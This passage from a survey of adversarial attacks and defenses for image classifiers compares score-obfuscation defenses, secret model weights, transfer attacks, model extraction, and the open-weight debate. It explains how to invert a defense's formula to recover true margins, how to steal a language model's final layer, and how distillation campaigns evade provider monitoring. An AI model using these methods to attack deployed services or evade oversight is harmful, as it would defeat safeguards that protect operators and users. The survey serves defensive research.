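Fu and colleagues defeated both versions with an attacker that minimizes the reported margin until 23 attempts in a row have failed, then maximizes it until progress stalls again, and so on. In the sawtooth example, maximizing lowers the true margin from 7 to 6.1, minimizing moves it across to 5.9, and maximizing again lowers it towards zero. On the ImageNet network RegNet-Y, with 2,500 queries, alternating in this way reduced accuracy under attack from 61.7 to 41.5 percent for AAA-sine and from 79.9 to 17.5 percent for the sawtooth.

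Dashtbani and colleagues describe the same idea under the name Pendulum. It raised Square Attack's success rate against AAA-sine on CIFAR-10 from 46 to 81 percent, though successful attacks took an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115. The attacker needs little knowledge of the defense and only has to try the other direction when progress stops, so the attack could be used even if, as Chen and colleagues had argued, real attackers wouldn't know which defense they faced.

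### Dashed Line Defense

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to mislead attackers in both directions. Let b be the start of the interval that contains the true margin, and r the distance from b to the margin. The service reports one of two values:

$$\text{high}=b+h\tau+(1-h)\,r,\qquad \text{low}=b+h\tau-h\,r$$

The choice depends on which of many narrow strips the margin falls in. With τ at 6, h at 0.3 and strips 0.12 wide, the results look erratic:

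| True margin | 2.94 | 2.82 | 2.70 | 1.50 | 1.38 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value used | High | Low | High | High | Low | High |
| Reported margin | 3.86 | 0.95 | 3.69 | 2.85 | 1.39 | 2.01 |

An attacker who tries to minimize the margin and reaches a true value of 2.82 sees a reported margin of 0.95. Every smaller true margin above zero is reported as higher than that, so the attack stalls. An attacker who tries to maximize the margin gets stuck at high reported values, which rise as the true margin grows.

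Two theorems cover a version of the defense that picks the high value at random with probability p. If no step changes the true margin by more than ε, and the margin starts at τ or above, an ordinary attack succeeds with probability at most p^⌊(τ − ε)/ε⌋. With p = 0.5, τ = 6 and ε = 1, this bound is 1 in 32. The guarantee is much weaker for attacks that take large steps, and with ε = 3 and the same p and τ, the bound is 50 percent.

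The second theorem covers the alternating attack but gives only a minimum for the expected number of changes of direction. With the same numbers and ε = 1, that minimum is two changes, which would hardly delay an attacker.

The experiments are more encouraging. The table gives RegNet-Y's accuracy after 2,500 queries of Square Attack with each of four rules for accepting changes. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts changes that look worse, but less often as the attack goes on.

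| Attacker's rule | No defense | Image noise of 0.02 | AAA-sine | AAA sawtooth | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only improvements | 3.1% | 53.8% | 61.7% | 79.9% | 76.4% |
| Accept half of the worse changes | 32.4% | 56.3% | 62.1% | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Simulated annealing | 61.5% | 58.4% | 62.6% | 68.5% | 66.3% |
| Alternate directions | 6.9% | 58.2% | 41.5% | 17.5% | 77.7% |

Dashed Line Defense has the highest worst-case accuracy, 66.3 percent. But the attack that produced this figure was weak, since it left even the undefended model with 61.5 percent accuracy. Fu and colleagues chose general search rules rather than an attack that exploits the defense's formula.

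The formula seems to have a serious weakness, because an attacker who knows τ and h can recover the true margin from a single answer and then run an ordinary attack. In the first interval, low values always lie between 0 and 1.8 and high values between 1.8 and 6. A reported margin of 3.86 must therefore be a high value, and the true margin is (3.86 − 1.8)/0.7 ≈ 2.94. A reported 0.95 must be a low value, which gives (1.8 − 0.95)/0.3 ≈ 2.8. The same calculation works in every interval.

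The settings used in the paper are public. If an operator chose different ones, an attacker could estimate them by querying a series of blends between two images and plotting the reported margins. The operator could make this harder by changing the settings often or rounding the scores. AAA's sawtooth has the same problem, because applying its formula twice gives back the original margin. The adjustment for confidence would make the result less exact.

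Fu and colleagues recommend the fixed version over the random one because an attacker can expose the latter by repeating queries. The attacker sends the same image until two different margins come back. The larger margin must be the high value, which falls steadily as the attack progresses within an interval. Fu and colleagues estimate that getting both margins takes five queries on average when p is 0.5, but the correct average is three, one for the first margin and an average of two more for the other.

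### Gradient Confusion Defense

The defense from Javeri's group calculates a misleading answer separately for each image. It uses the model's own gradients, which the operator has and the attacker doesn't, to work out how every class's logit responds to every pixel. It then looks for altered probabilities that would make the attacker infer a direction as different as possible from the true one, while keeping the top label and limiting the total change in the probabilities. To save time on ImageNet, it directly alters the probabilities of only 20 of the 1,000 classes. Javeri and colleagues put the extra computing time at about 15 percent.

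Their first theorem, on attacks that estimate gradients, has the same weakness as the bound for random noise, because it only raises an upper limit on the attacker's difficulty. The second gives a lower limit on how often an attacker using random search misjudges a change. For very small changes, this limit is the angle between the true and inferred gradients divided by 180°. For larger changes, the theorem subtracts a correction that grows with the number of pixel values, so the guarantee may disappear for a real image.

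In ten ImageNet examples, the average angles ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, with many near 50°. An attacker whose inferred direction is off by 50° would misjudge about 28 percent of very small changes. A small step in that direction would still make about 64 percent as much progress as an equal step in the true direction, since cos 50° ≈ 0.64. The angles alone therefore don't seem to explain why so many attacks failed, and Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish the cause.

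The attacks often failed, at least with a limit of 1,000 queries. On CIFAR-10, Gradient Confusion cut Square Attack's success rate under the L-infinity bound from 99 percent to 31 percent, compared with 43 percent for AAA-sine and 47 percent for random scaling. But AAA-sine did better on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet model with a different design, where the attack succeeded 27 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent against Gradient Confusion.

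Javeri and colleagues then tried averaging and Pendulum on the same model. The better of the two succeeded 41 percent of the time against AAA-sine, 36 percent against random scaling and 30 percent against Gradient Confusion. Neither is a demanding test of Gradient Confusion. Averaging is useless against it because it always gives the same answer to the same image, and Pendulum was built for AAA's regular waves. Both apparently did worse than the unmodified attack. An attack designed for Gradient Confusion might do much better.

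### What honest customers lose

Altered scores are a problem for anyone who relies on them. Dashtbani and colleagues give the example of medical systems that act only on confident predictions. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The error was 2.7 percent for the undefended ResNet-18, 4.0 to 4.5 percent with random scaling, 3.0 to 4.5 percent with image noise, and 2.2 percent with AAA-sine.

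AAA's improvement comes from a standard correction that divides all the logits by a fixed number, which an operator could also use without AAA. An average can also hide large errors on individual images. Under Dashed Line Defense with the settings above, a two-class model should report 99.7 percent confidence for an image with a true margin of 5.94, but it would report about 50 percent. A nearly identical image with a margin of 5.82 would get 99.7 percent. A website that sends uncertain cases to human moderators would send them the first image unnecessarily.

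Gradient Confusion distorts the probabilities most. On ImageNet, its changes for all classes added up to an average of 0.58, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points from one class to others, compared with 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for image noise. The 0.58 average exceeds the limit of 0.5 that Javeri and colleagues had set, probably because the defense rescales the probabilities afterwards.

An operator with a stateful detector could alter only the answers to queries that match earlier ones, so most customers would get unaltered answers. This would also hide the detection threshold better than rejecting those queries would, but an attacker could still test for altered answers by sending one image several times and checking whether its scores stay the same. A customer whose holiday photos happened to match earlier queries would get unreliable answers without any warning.

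### Attackers who ignore the scores

Random scaling, AAA, Dashed Line Defense and Gradient Confusion don't change the model's predicted label, so a label-only attack works as well against them as against an undefended model. They therefore can't force an attacker to use more queries than the best label-only attack needs. For an attacker who accepts any wrong label, that may be only a few hundred queries, or about 20 on some labelling services.

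Noise in the image or the hidden layers interferes with label-only attacks. Byun and colleagues explain that these attacks work close to the decision boundary, where a little noise can flip the label and send a binary search into the wrong half. The attacker can respond by repeating the query and taking a majority vote. If the more likely label appears 60 percent of the time, a vote over 101 queries identifies it about 98 percent of the time.

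Random labels may even help someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter. An attacker can upload a borderline version repeatedly until it gets through by chance, though each failure may count as a flagged query. Nguyen and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the image fools the model on average, so their definition would not count this as a success.

### Independent tests

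Two outside groups at different universities, Fu's and Dashtbani's, have tested image noise and AAA, two of the older defenses. Both groups found that AAA-sine fails against an attacker who alternates directions. Dashtbani's group also tested noise in hidden layers and in the logits.

Random scaling has had less outside testing. Javeri and colleagues tested it, but AmirMahdi Sadeghzadeh is an author of both their paper and the random scaling paper, so the test wasn't fully independent. No outside group seems to have published an attack on Dashed Line Defense or Gradient Confusion, and Javeri's comparison doesn't include Dashed Line Defense. Gradient Confusion has been public only since October 2026. All the results in this section come from research models, not commercial services.

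## How much protection secret model weights give

Most of the services described so far keep their models' weights secret. That secrecy could protect a service by making attacks impossible, making them harder, or giving the operator a chance to notice them and respond. Evidence for one of these effects is weak evidence for the others.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers have long distrusted secrecy as a defense. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble", as translated in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025). Designers of modern ciphers follow this rule by publishing the algorithm and keeping only a short key secret.

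*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) cites Kerckhoffs's principle as the reason to assume that attackers know how a defense works. But the principle allows a secret key, so it doesn't settle whether an operator may rely on keeping the weights secret.

Secret weights protect a classifier less well than a secret key protects an encrypted message, mainly because an attacker needs the key to read the message but doesn't need the weights to fool the classifier. Weights are also a much larger secret. A cipher key may be 16 bytes long, whereas the 25.6 million weights of a ResNet-50 take up about 100 megabytes. An operator can replace a leaked key in seconds, which makes everything the attacker has learned useless. Replacing leaked weights requires training, and a new model trained for the same task may share many of the old one's mistakes.

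Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed a defense that transforms each input to a classifier using a secret key, while the algorithm is public. They report that it worked against well-known attacks by people without the key. A key is easier to guard than a whole model, but an attacker can still query the service and learn from its answers.

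Hall and colleagues object to secrecy as the main protection because it encourages false confidence and prevents outsiders from finding flaws. They don't claim that secrecy is useless, and a well-defended system is harder to attack if its design is also hidden.

### Ways around secret weights

An attacker without the weights can still query the service. The recent label-only attacks described earlier needed about 20 queries per image to change the top label on several commercial services.

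Transfer attacks avoid most of those queries, but they need surrogate models that resemble the target. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies attacks that make AI agents ignore price limits, used openly available models to attack GPT-4o. Attacks built with one surrogate succeeded 13 or 16 percent of the time, depending on the model, and attacks built with both succeeded 41 percent of the time. A change that fools two models is less likely to depend on a quirk of either. Adding two more surrogates raised the success rate only to 45 percent. In a small additional test, the attack succeeded on 82 percent of images against CLIP, a public model that matches images with captions, but on only 39 to 52 percent against three other image encoders.

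Other transfer attacks have done better. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90 percent on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 without querying them. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used a single public CLIP model and an L-infinity bound of 16/255, and reports 80 percent on Claude-3.5-Sonnet, 64 percent on GPT-4 and 54 percent on GPT-4o. That paper's definition of success is generous, because the percentages add up only if successes include the 28 percent of Claude tests in which the model named both the real object and the attacker's target. Newer commercial models have resisted older transfer attacks better.

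Hybrid attackers use a surrogate to guide their queries, and they can also use the target's answers to improve the surrogate, as Suya and colleagues explain. BASES, for example, combines several public models and uses the target's answers to adjust how much each one counts. In *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), BASES with ten surrogates succeeded on 81 percent of images against an ordinary ResNet-50 at an L-infinity bound of 4/255. Label-only attackers can use surrogates too. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) found that adding surrogates trained on ImageNet improved its attack on CLIP, even though CLIP was trained very differently.

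### Copying a model through its API

An attacker who can't find a good surrogate can make one by sending the service many inputs and training a new model on its answers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces this method for image classifiers to Papernot and colleagues' 2017 attack. It also distinguishes copies that match the target on ordinary inputs from copies that match it even on adversarial ones. Someone who wants a cheap substitute for the service needs only the first kind, but a transfer attack works best if the copy also makes the target's mistakes.

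The number of queries needed to copy a model varies widely. *DivQAT* (2025) describes KnockoffNets, which copies an image classifier by querying it with random public pictures. Methods that generate their own query images usually succeed too, but they need millions of queries.

Companies have copied language models on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Their alleged aim was to improve their own models rather than to create adversarial examples, so the figures show that mass copying is feasible but don't measure how useful the copies would be for a transfer attack.

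Recovering a model's weights is much harder than imitating its behaviour. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer exactly, apart from an unknown change of coordinates. A language model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, then multiplies the list by a matrix W, the layer they recovered, to get a score for every possible next token. There are far more tokens than numbers in the list, so the scores can't all vary independently.

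Suppose h is 2, there are three tokens, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The list (2, 1) gives scores of 2, 1 and 3, and the list (0.5, 3) gives 0.5, 3 and 3.5. The third score is always the sum of the other two. An attacker who collects enough outputs can see that three scores come from only two numbers. In a real model, the attacker puts the scores from n different prompts into a matrix

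$$Q = WH$$

where each column of H is the hidden list for one prompt. Once n exceeds h, the number of independent columns in Q stops growing, which reveals h. A standard factorization of Q then gives WG, where G is an unknown h × h matrix.

The APIs returned scores only for a few top tokens. But they also let customers raise the scores of chosen tokens, so an attacker could bring other tokens into the top few and reconstruct the full list of scores.

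Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final layer of two of OpenAI's smaller models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They estimated that the same attack on gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

The recovered layer was a small part of each model. In the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, which has a hidden list of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this layer would contain 131 million weights, or about 2 percent of the total. Knowing the layer doesn't let an attacker calculate how changing an input would change the answer, because that also depends on all the earlier layers. The method also wouldn't work on an ImageNet ResNet-50, because that model turns 2,048 internal numbers into only 1,000 scores. Carlini and colleagues say that existing methods for recovering entire networks don't scale to production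 language models.

Weights can also leak, most easily when a company puts the model on its customers' devices, as happened with Apple's NeuralHash.

With this many ways in, secret weights clearly don't make attacks impossible.

### The same model with and without its weights

Secret weights make attacks harder on some models more than on others. Djilani and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 5,000 ImageNet images. They allowed every pixel value to change by up to 4/255 and counted any wrong label as a success. The white-box results come from AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

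| Attack | What the attacker used | Success, ordinary ResNet-50 | Success, adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | The target's weights | Not given | 43.8% |
| Square Attack | Queries returning scores | Over 40% | 16.1% |
| SignFlip | Queries returning labels | 40% or less | 4.3% |
| LGV | A public model | 90.1% | 2.9% |
| TREMBA | Public models and queries | 89.6% | 3.6% |
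| BASES | Public models and queries | 81.1% | 2.8% |

Keeping the weights secret gave the ordinary model very little protection, since even a perfect white-box attack could have raised the success rate by only about 10 percentage points over LGV. For the adversarially trained model, hiding the weights reduced the best success rate from 43.8 to 16.1 percent. Adversarial training seems to remove many of the weaknesses that ordinary models share, and those that remain are harder to find without the weights.

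The attackers' choice of surrogates explains some of this difference, because the surrogates in the table were ordinary models. Djilani and colleagues also attacked Swin-L, one of the most robust ImageNet models available. AutoAttack succeeded on 26.0 percent of images, while BASES succeeded on 1.3 percent with ordinary surrogates and 12.6 percent with robust ones. One of the robust surrogates was a smaller model trained by the same team and in the same way as Swin-L, so the attacker had an unusually good match. On the ordinary ResNet-50, robust surrogates reduced BASES's success rate from 81 to 18 percent. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of model a service uses can try both kinds of surrogate.

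The black-box figures may also rise as attacks improve, since they measure only what current algorithms achieve. Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the query limits for BASES and TREMBA, but both attacks still did far worse on the adversarially trained model than on the ordinary one.

An attacker with the weights can also run any black-box attack, so a good white-box test gives an upper bound on how often black-box attacks succeed. But the defenses that do best on that test may not do best against black-box attacks. One model in the study combined a robust network with an ordinary one and came second on a public ranking based on AutoAttack. Against several black-box attacks, it did worse than models with plain adversarial training, probably because its ordinary network resembled the attackers' surrogate models.

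### Obfuscated gradients

A white-box test can also mislead if the attack fails for the wrong reason. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. Pixels at 0.43 and 0.431 both become 0.4, so a tiny change has no effect on the score. The gradient is therefore zero, and an attack that follows it has no direction to move in. But if the attacker raises the pixel to 0.46, it rounds to 0.5, and the score changes much as it would without the defense. The defense has hardly moved the decision boundary and has only made it harder to find.

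Rounding can deprive an attacker of useful gradients, an effect researchers call obfuscated gradients or gradient masking. The attacker can get around it by ignoring the rounding when calculating the gradient, querying the model, or transferring an adversarial example from a model without the defense.

Masking can also arise by accident. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) explains that adversarial training often teaches a model to make its gradients useless to the particular attack used in training. In the case it describes, adversarial examples computed on a different model caused larger errors than those computed on the defended one. Knowing the weights can't make an attacker weaker, so when a black-box attack beats a white-box one, it is a clear sign that the white-box attack wasn't good enough.

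Secret weights and reshaped scores both stop an attacker from calculating a gradient, but they leave the model's decision boundary where it is. An operator who relies on either should find out how the model performs without it.

### A defense designed for secret weights

In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) report the most favourable results for secrecy. They assume that an attacker can use any public model as a surrogate but can't train a new one, and that other defenses will stop query-based attacks. Under these assumptions, the defender can prepare for a limited set of transfer attacks instead of every possible perturbation.

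PubDef trains the secret model on adversarial examples computed in advance on three or four public models. These models come from groups trained in different ways, including ordinary training, adversarial training and training on corrupted images. Leaving out one group reduced accuracy under attack by as much as 32 percentage points. Computing the examples in advance also makes training faster. The developers estimate that 50 rounds of PubDef training take about as long as 26 rounds of adversarial training.

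They tested the defense against 264 attacks, pairing each of 11 attack algorithms with each of 24 public models, and reported the defended model's accuracy under the most successful attack.

| Model, all ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under the strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| PubDef | 78.6% | 63.0% |

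On CIFAR-10, PubDef's accuracy was 96.1 percent on ordinary images and 88.6 percent under attack, compared with 85.3 and 68.8 percent for adversarial training. Its accuracy dropped by only 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 on ImageNet when the attacks were ones it hadn't seen in training.

The ImageNet comparison probably exaggerates PubDef's advantage under attack. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 36.2 percent here against supposedly black-box attacks, close to the 35.0 percent that Djilani's group lists for it against white-box attacks. In Djilani's tests, transfer attacks from ordinary public models succeeded on fewer than 4 percent of images for this model, which would leave its accuracy at about 61 percent. The most likely explanation for the lower score here is that the 24 surrogates included this model, which was public, or a close relative. A company that did its own adversarial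 training and kept the weights secret might therefore resist transfer attacks nearly as well as PubDef. PubDef's much higher accuracy on ordinary images would still be a large advantage, because most of a service's users aren't attackers.

PubDef depends heavily on its assumptions. An attacker who has the weights can reduce its accuracy to zero. It is also weak against query-based attacks unless the operator adds another defense, such as random noise in the image. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack.

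| Model | Noise | No attack | After 100 queries | After 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | None | 96.3% | 36.6% | 0.2% |
| Undefended | 0.02 | 89.2% | 75.4% | 66.2% |
| Adversarially trained | None | 85.3% | 77.9% | 67.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 0.02 | 85.0% | 81.7% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | None | 96.1% | 55.2% | 8.8% |
| PubDef | 0.02 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 79.8% |

With noise, PubDef is slightly better than adversarial training in every column. But the noise lowers its accuracy on ordinary images by 7 points, which is most of its lead. Also, 1,000 queries is a small number for an attacker who pays a fraction of a cent for each.

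Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could train a private surrogate, for instance by using the service to label images. They tested only L-infinity-bounded perturbations, so the results don't cover the rotations, blended images and other obvious edits that have fooled commercial services.

### Watching and responding

A company that hosts its model can log queries, limit or ban customers, filter answers and replace the model at any time. These controls may be the most valuable benefit of keeping the weights secret, but they only help if the company uses them.

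Providers catch some large campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract the private reasoning that its models write before answering. The earliest known activity was in the first week of July 2026, and OpenAI announced on September 30 that it had disrupted the campaign, so the campaign may have run for almost three months.

Attackers can make monitoring harder by spreading their queries. The campaigns that Anthropic reported averaged only about 670 exchanges per account. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes groups that send requests through several cloud providers and resellers, and switch automatically when one route is blocked. Each query may look normal, so the provider has to look for patterns across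 many of them, as *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out. Query-based attacks on image classifiers are hard to detect for the same reason, and OARS evaded detectors built to find such patterns.

Outsiders know little about how well providers' defenses work in practice. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of language-model services and found that researchers had tested defenses on production services less than half as often as they had tested attacks.

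Monitoring helps least against transfer attacks. The attacker makes the image on a private computer and may upload only the finished version, which leaves no sequence of queries to detect. These attacks also did best against the ordinary ResNet-50. Secrecy is therefore a poor main defense for an ordinary classifier, even if its operator monitors every query.

### Releasing or withholding weights

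Withholding a model's weights protects it less when attackers can get a similar model. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, less than a year behind the leading closed ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may use open models to find flaws in similar closed models. Releasing a model's weights can therefore expose other developers' models. Djilani's results suggest the same problem for image classifiers, because each new robust public model gives attackers a better surrogate for robust private ones.

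*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that after a model's weights are released, the developer can no longer withdraw access or monitor how people use the model. Anyone with a language model's weights can also retrain it to remove its safeguards.

Supporters of releasing model weights reply that it helps defenders too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that defenders can inspect and adapt open models on their own computers, which speeds up their response to attacks and makes them less dependent on a few companies. Hall and colleagues note that in computer security, outside scrutiny has led to faster fixes.

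In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) doubt that this experience carries over to language models. Programmers can often fix a security flaw in a few lines of code, and users have a reason to install the fix because it protects them. Language models have no repair that is both as easy and as reliable, because fine-tuning may only hide a flaw and retraining from scratch is expensive. An attacker who wants to misuse the model can also keep the old version.

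These objections apply less strongly to a content filter. An image classifier is usually much cheaper to retrain than a large language model. The attacker also has to fool the copy that the platform runs, so keeping an old version isn't enough. Until the platform retrains its filter, an attacker can practise on the released version without paying for queries or risking an account. Retraining would make that version an outdated surrogate, though it might still be a good one. A platform that wants outside scrutiny could give selected researchers the weights under an agreement, which would keep most of these obstacles in place for attackers.

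*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach, in which developers share more capable models only after showing that doing so is safe. For a classifier, the obvious evidence is a white-box test, which estimates how accurate the model will be under attack once attackers have the weights. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 would keep about 35 percent accuracy, so releasing its weights would give up relatively little protection. PubDef's accuracy would fall to zero, and its developers rightly recommend it only for models whose weights can stay secret.
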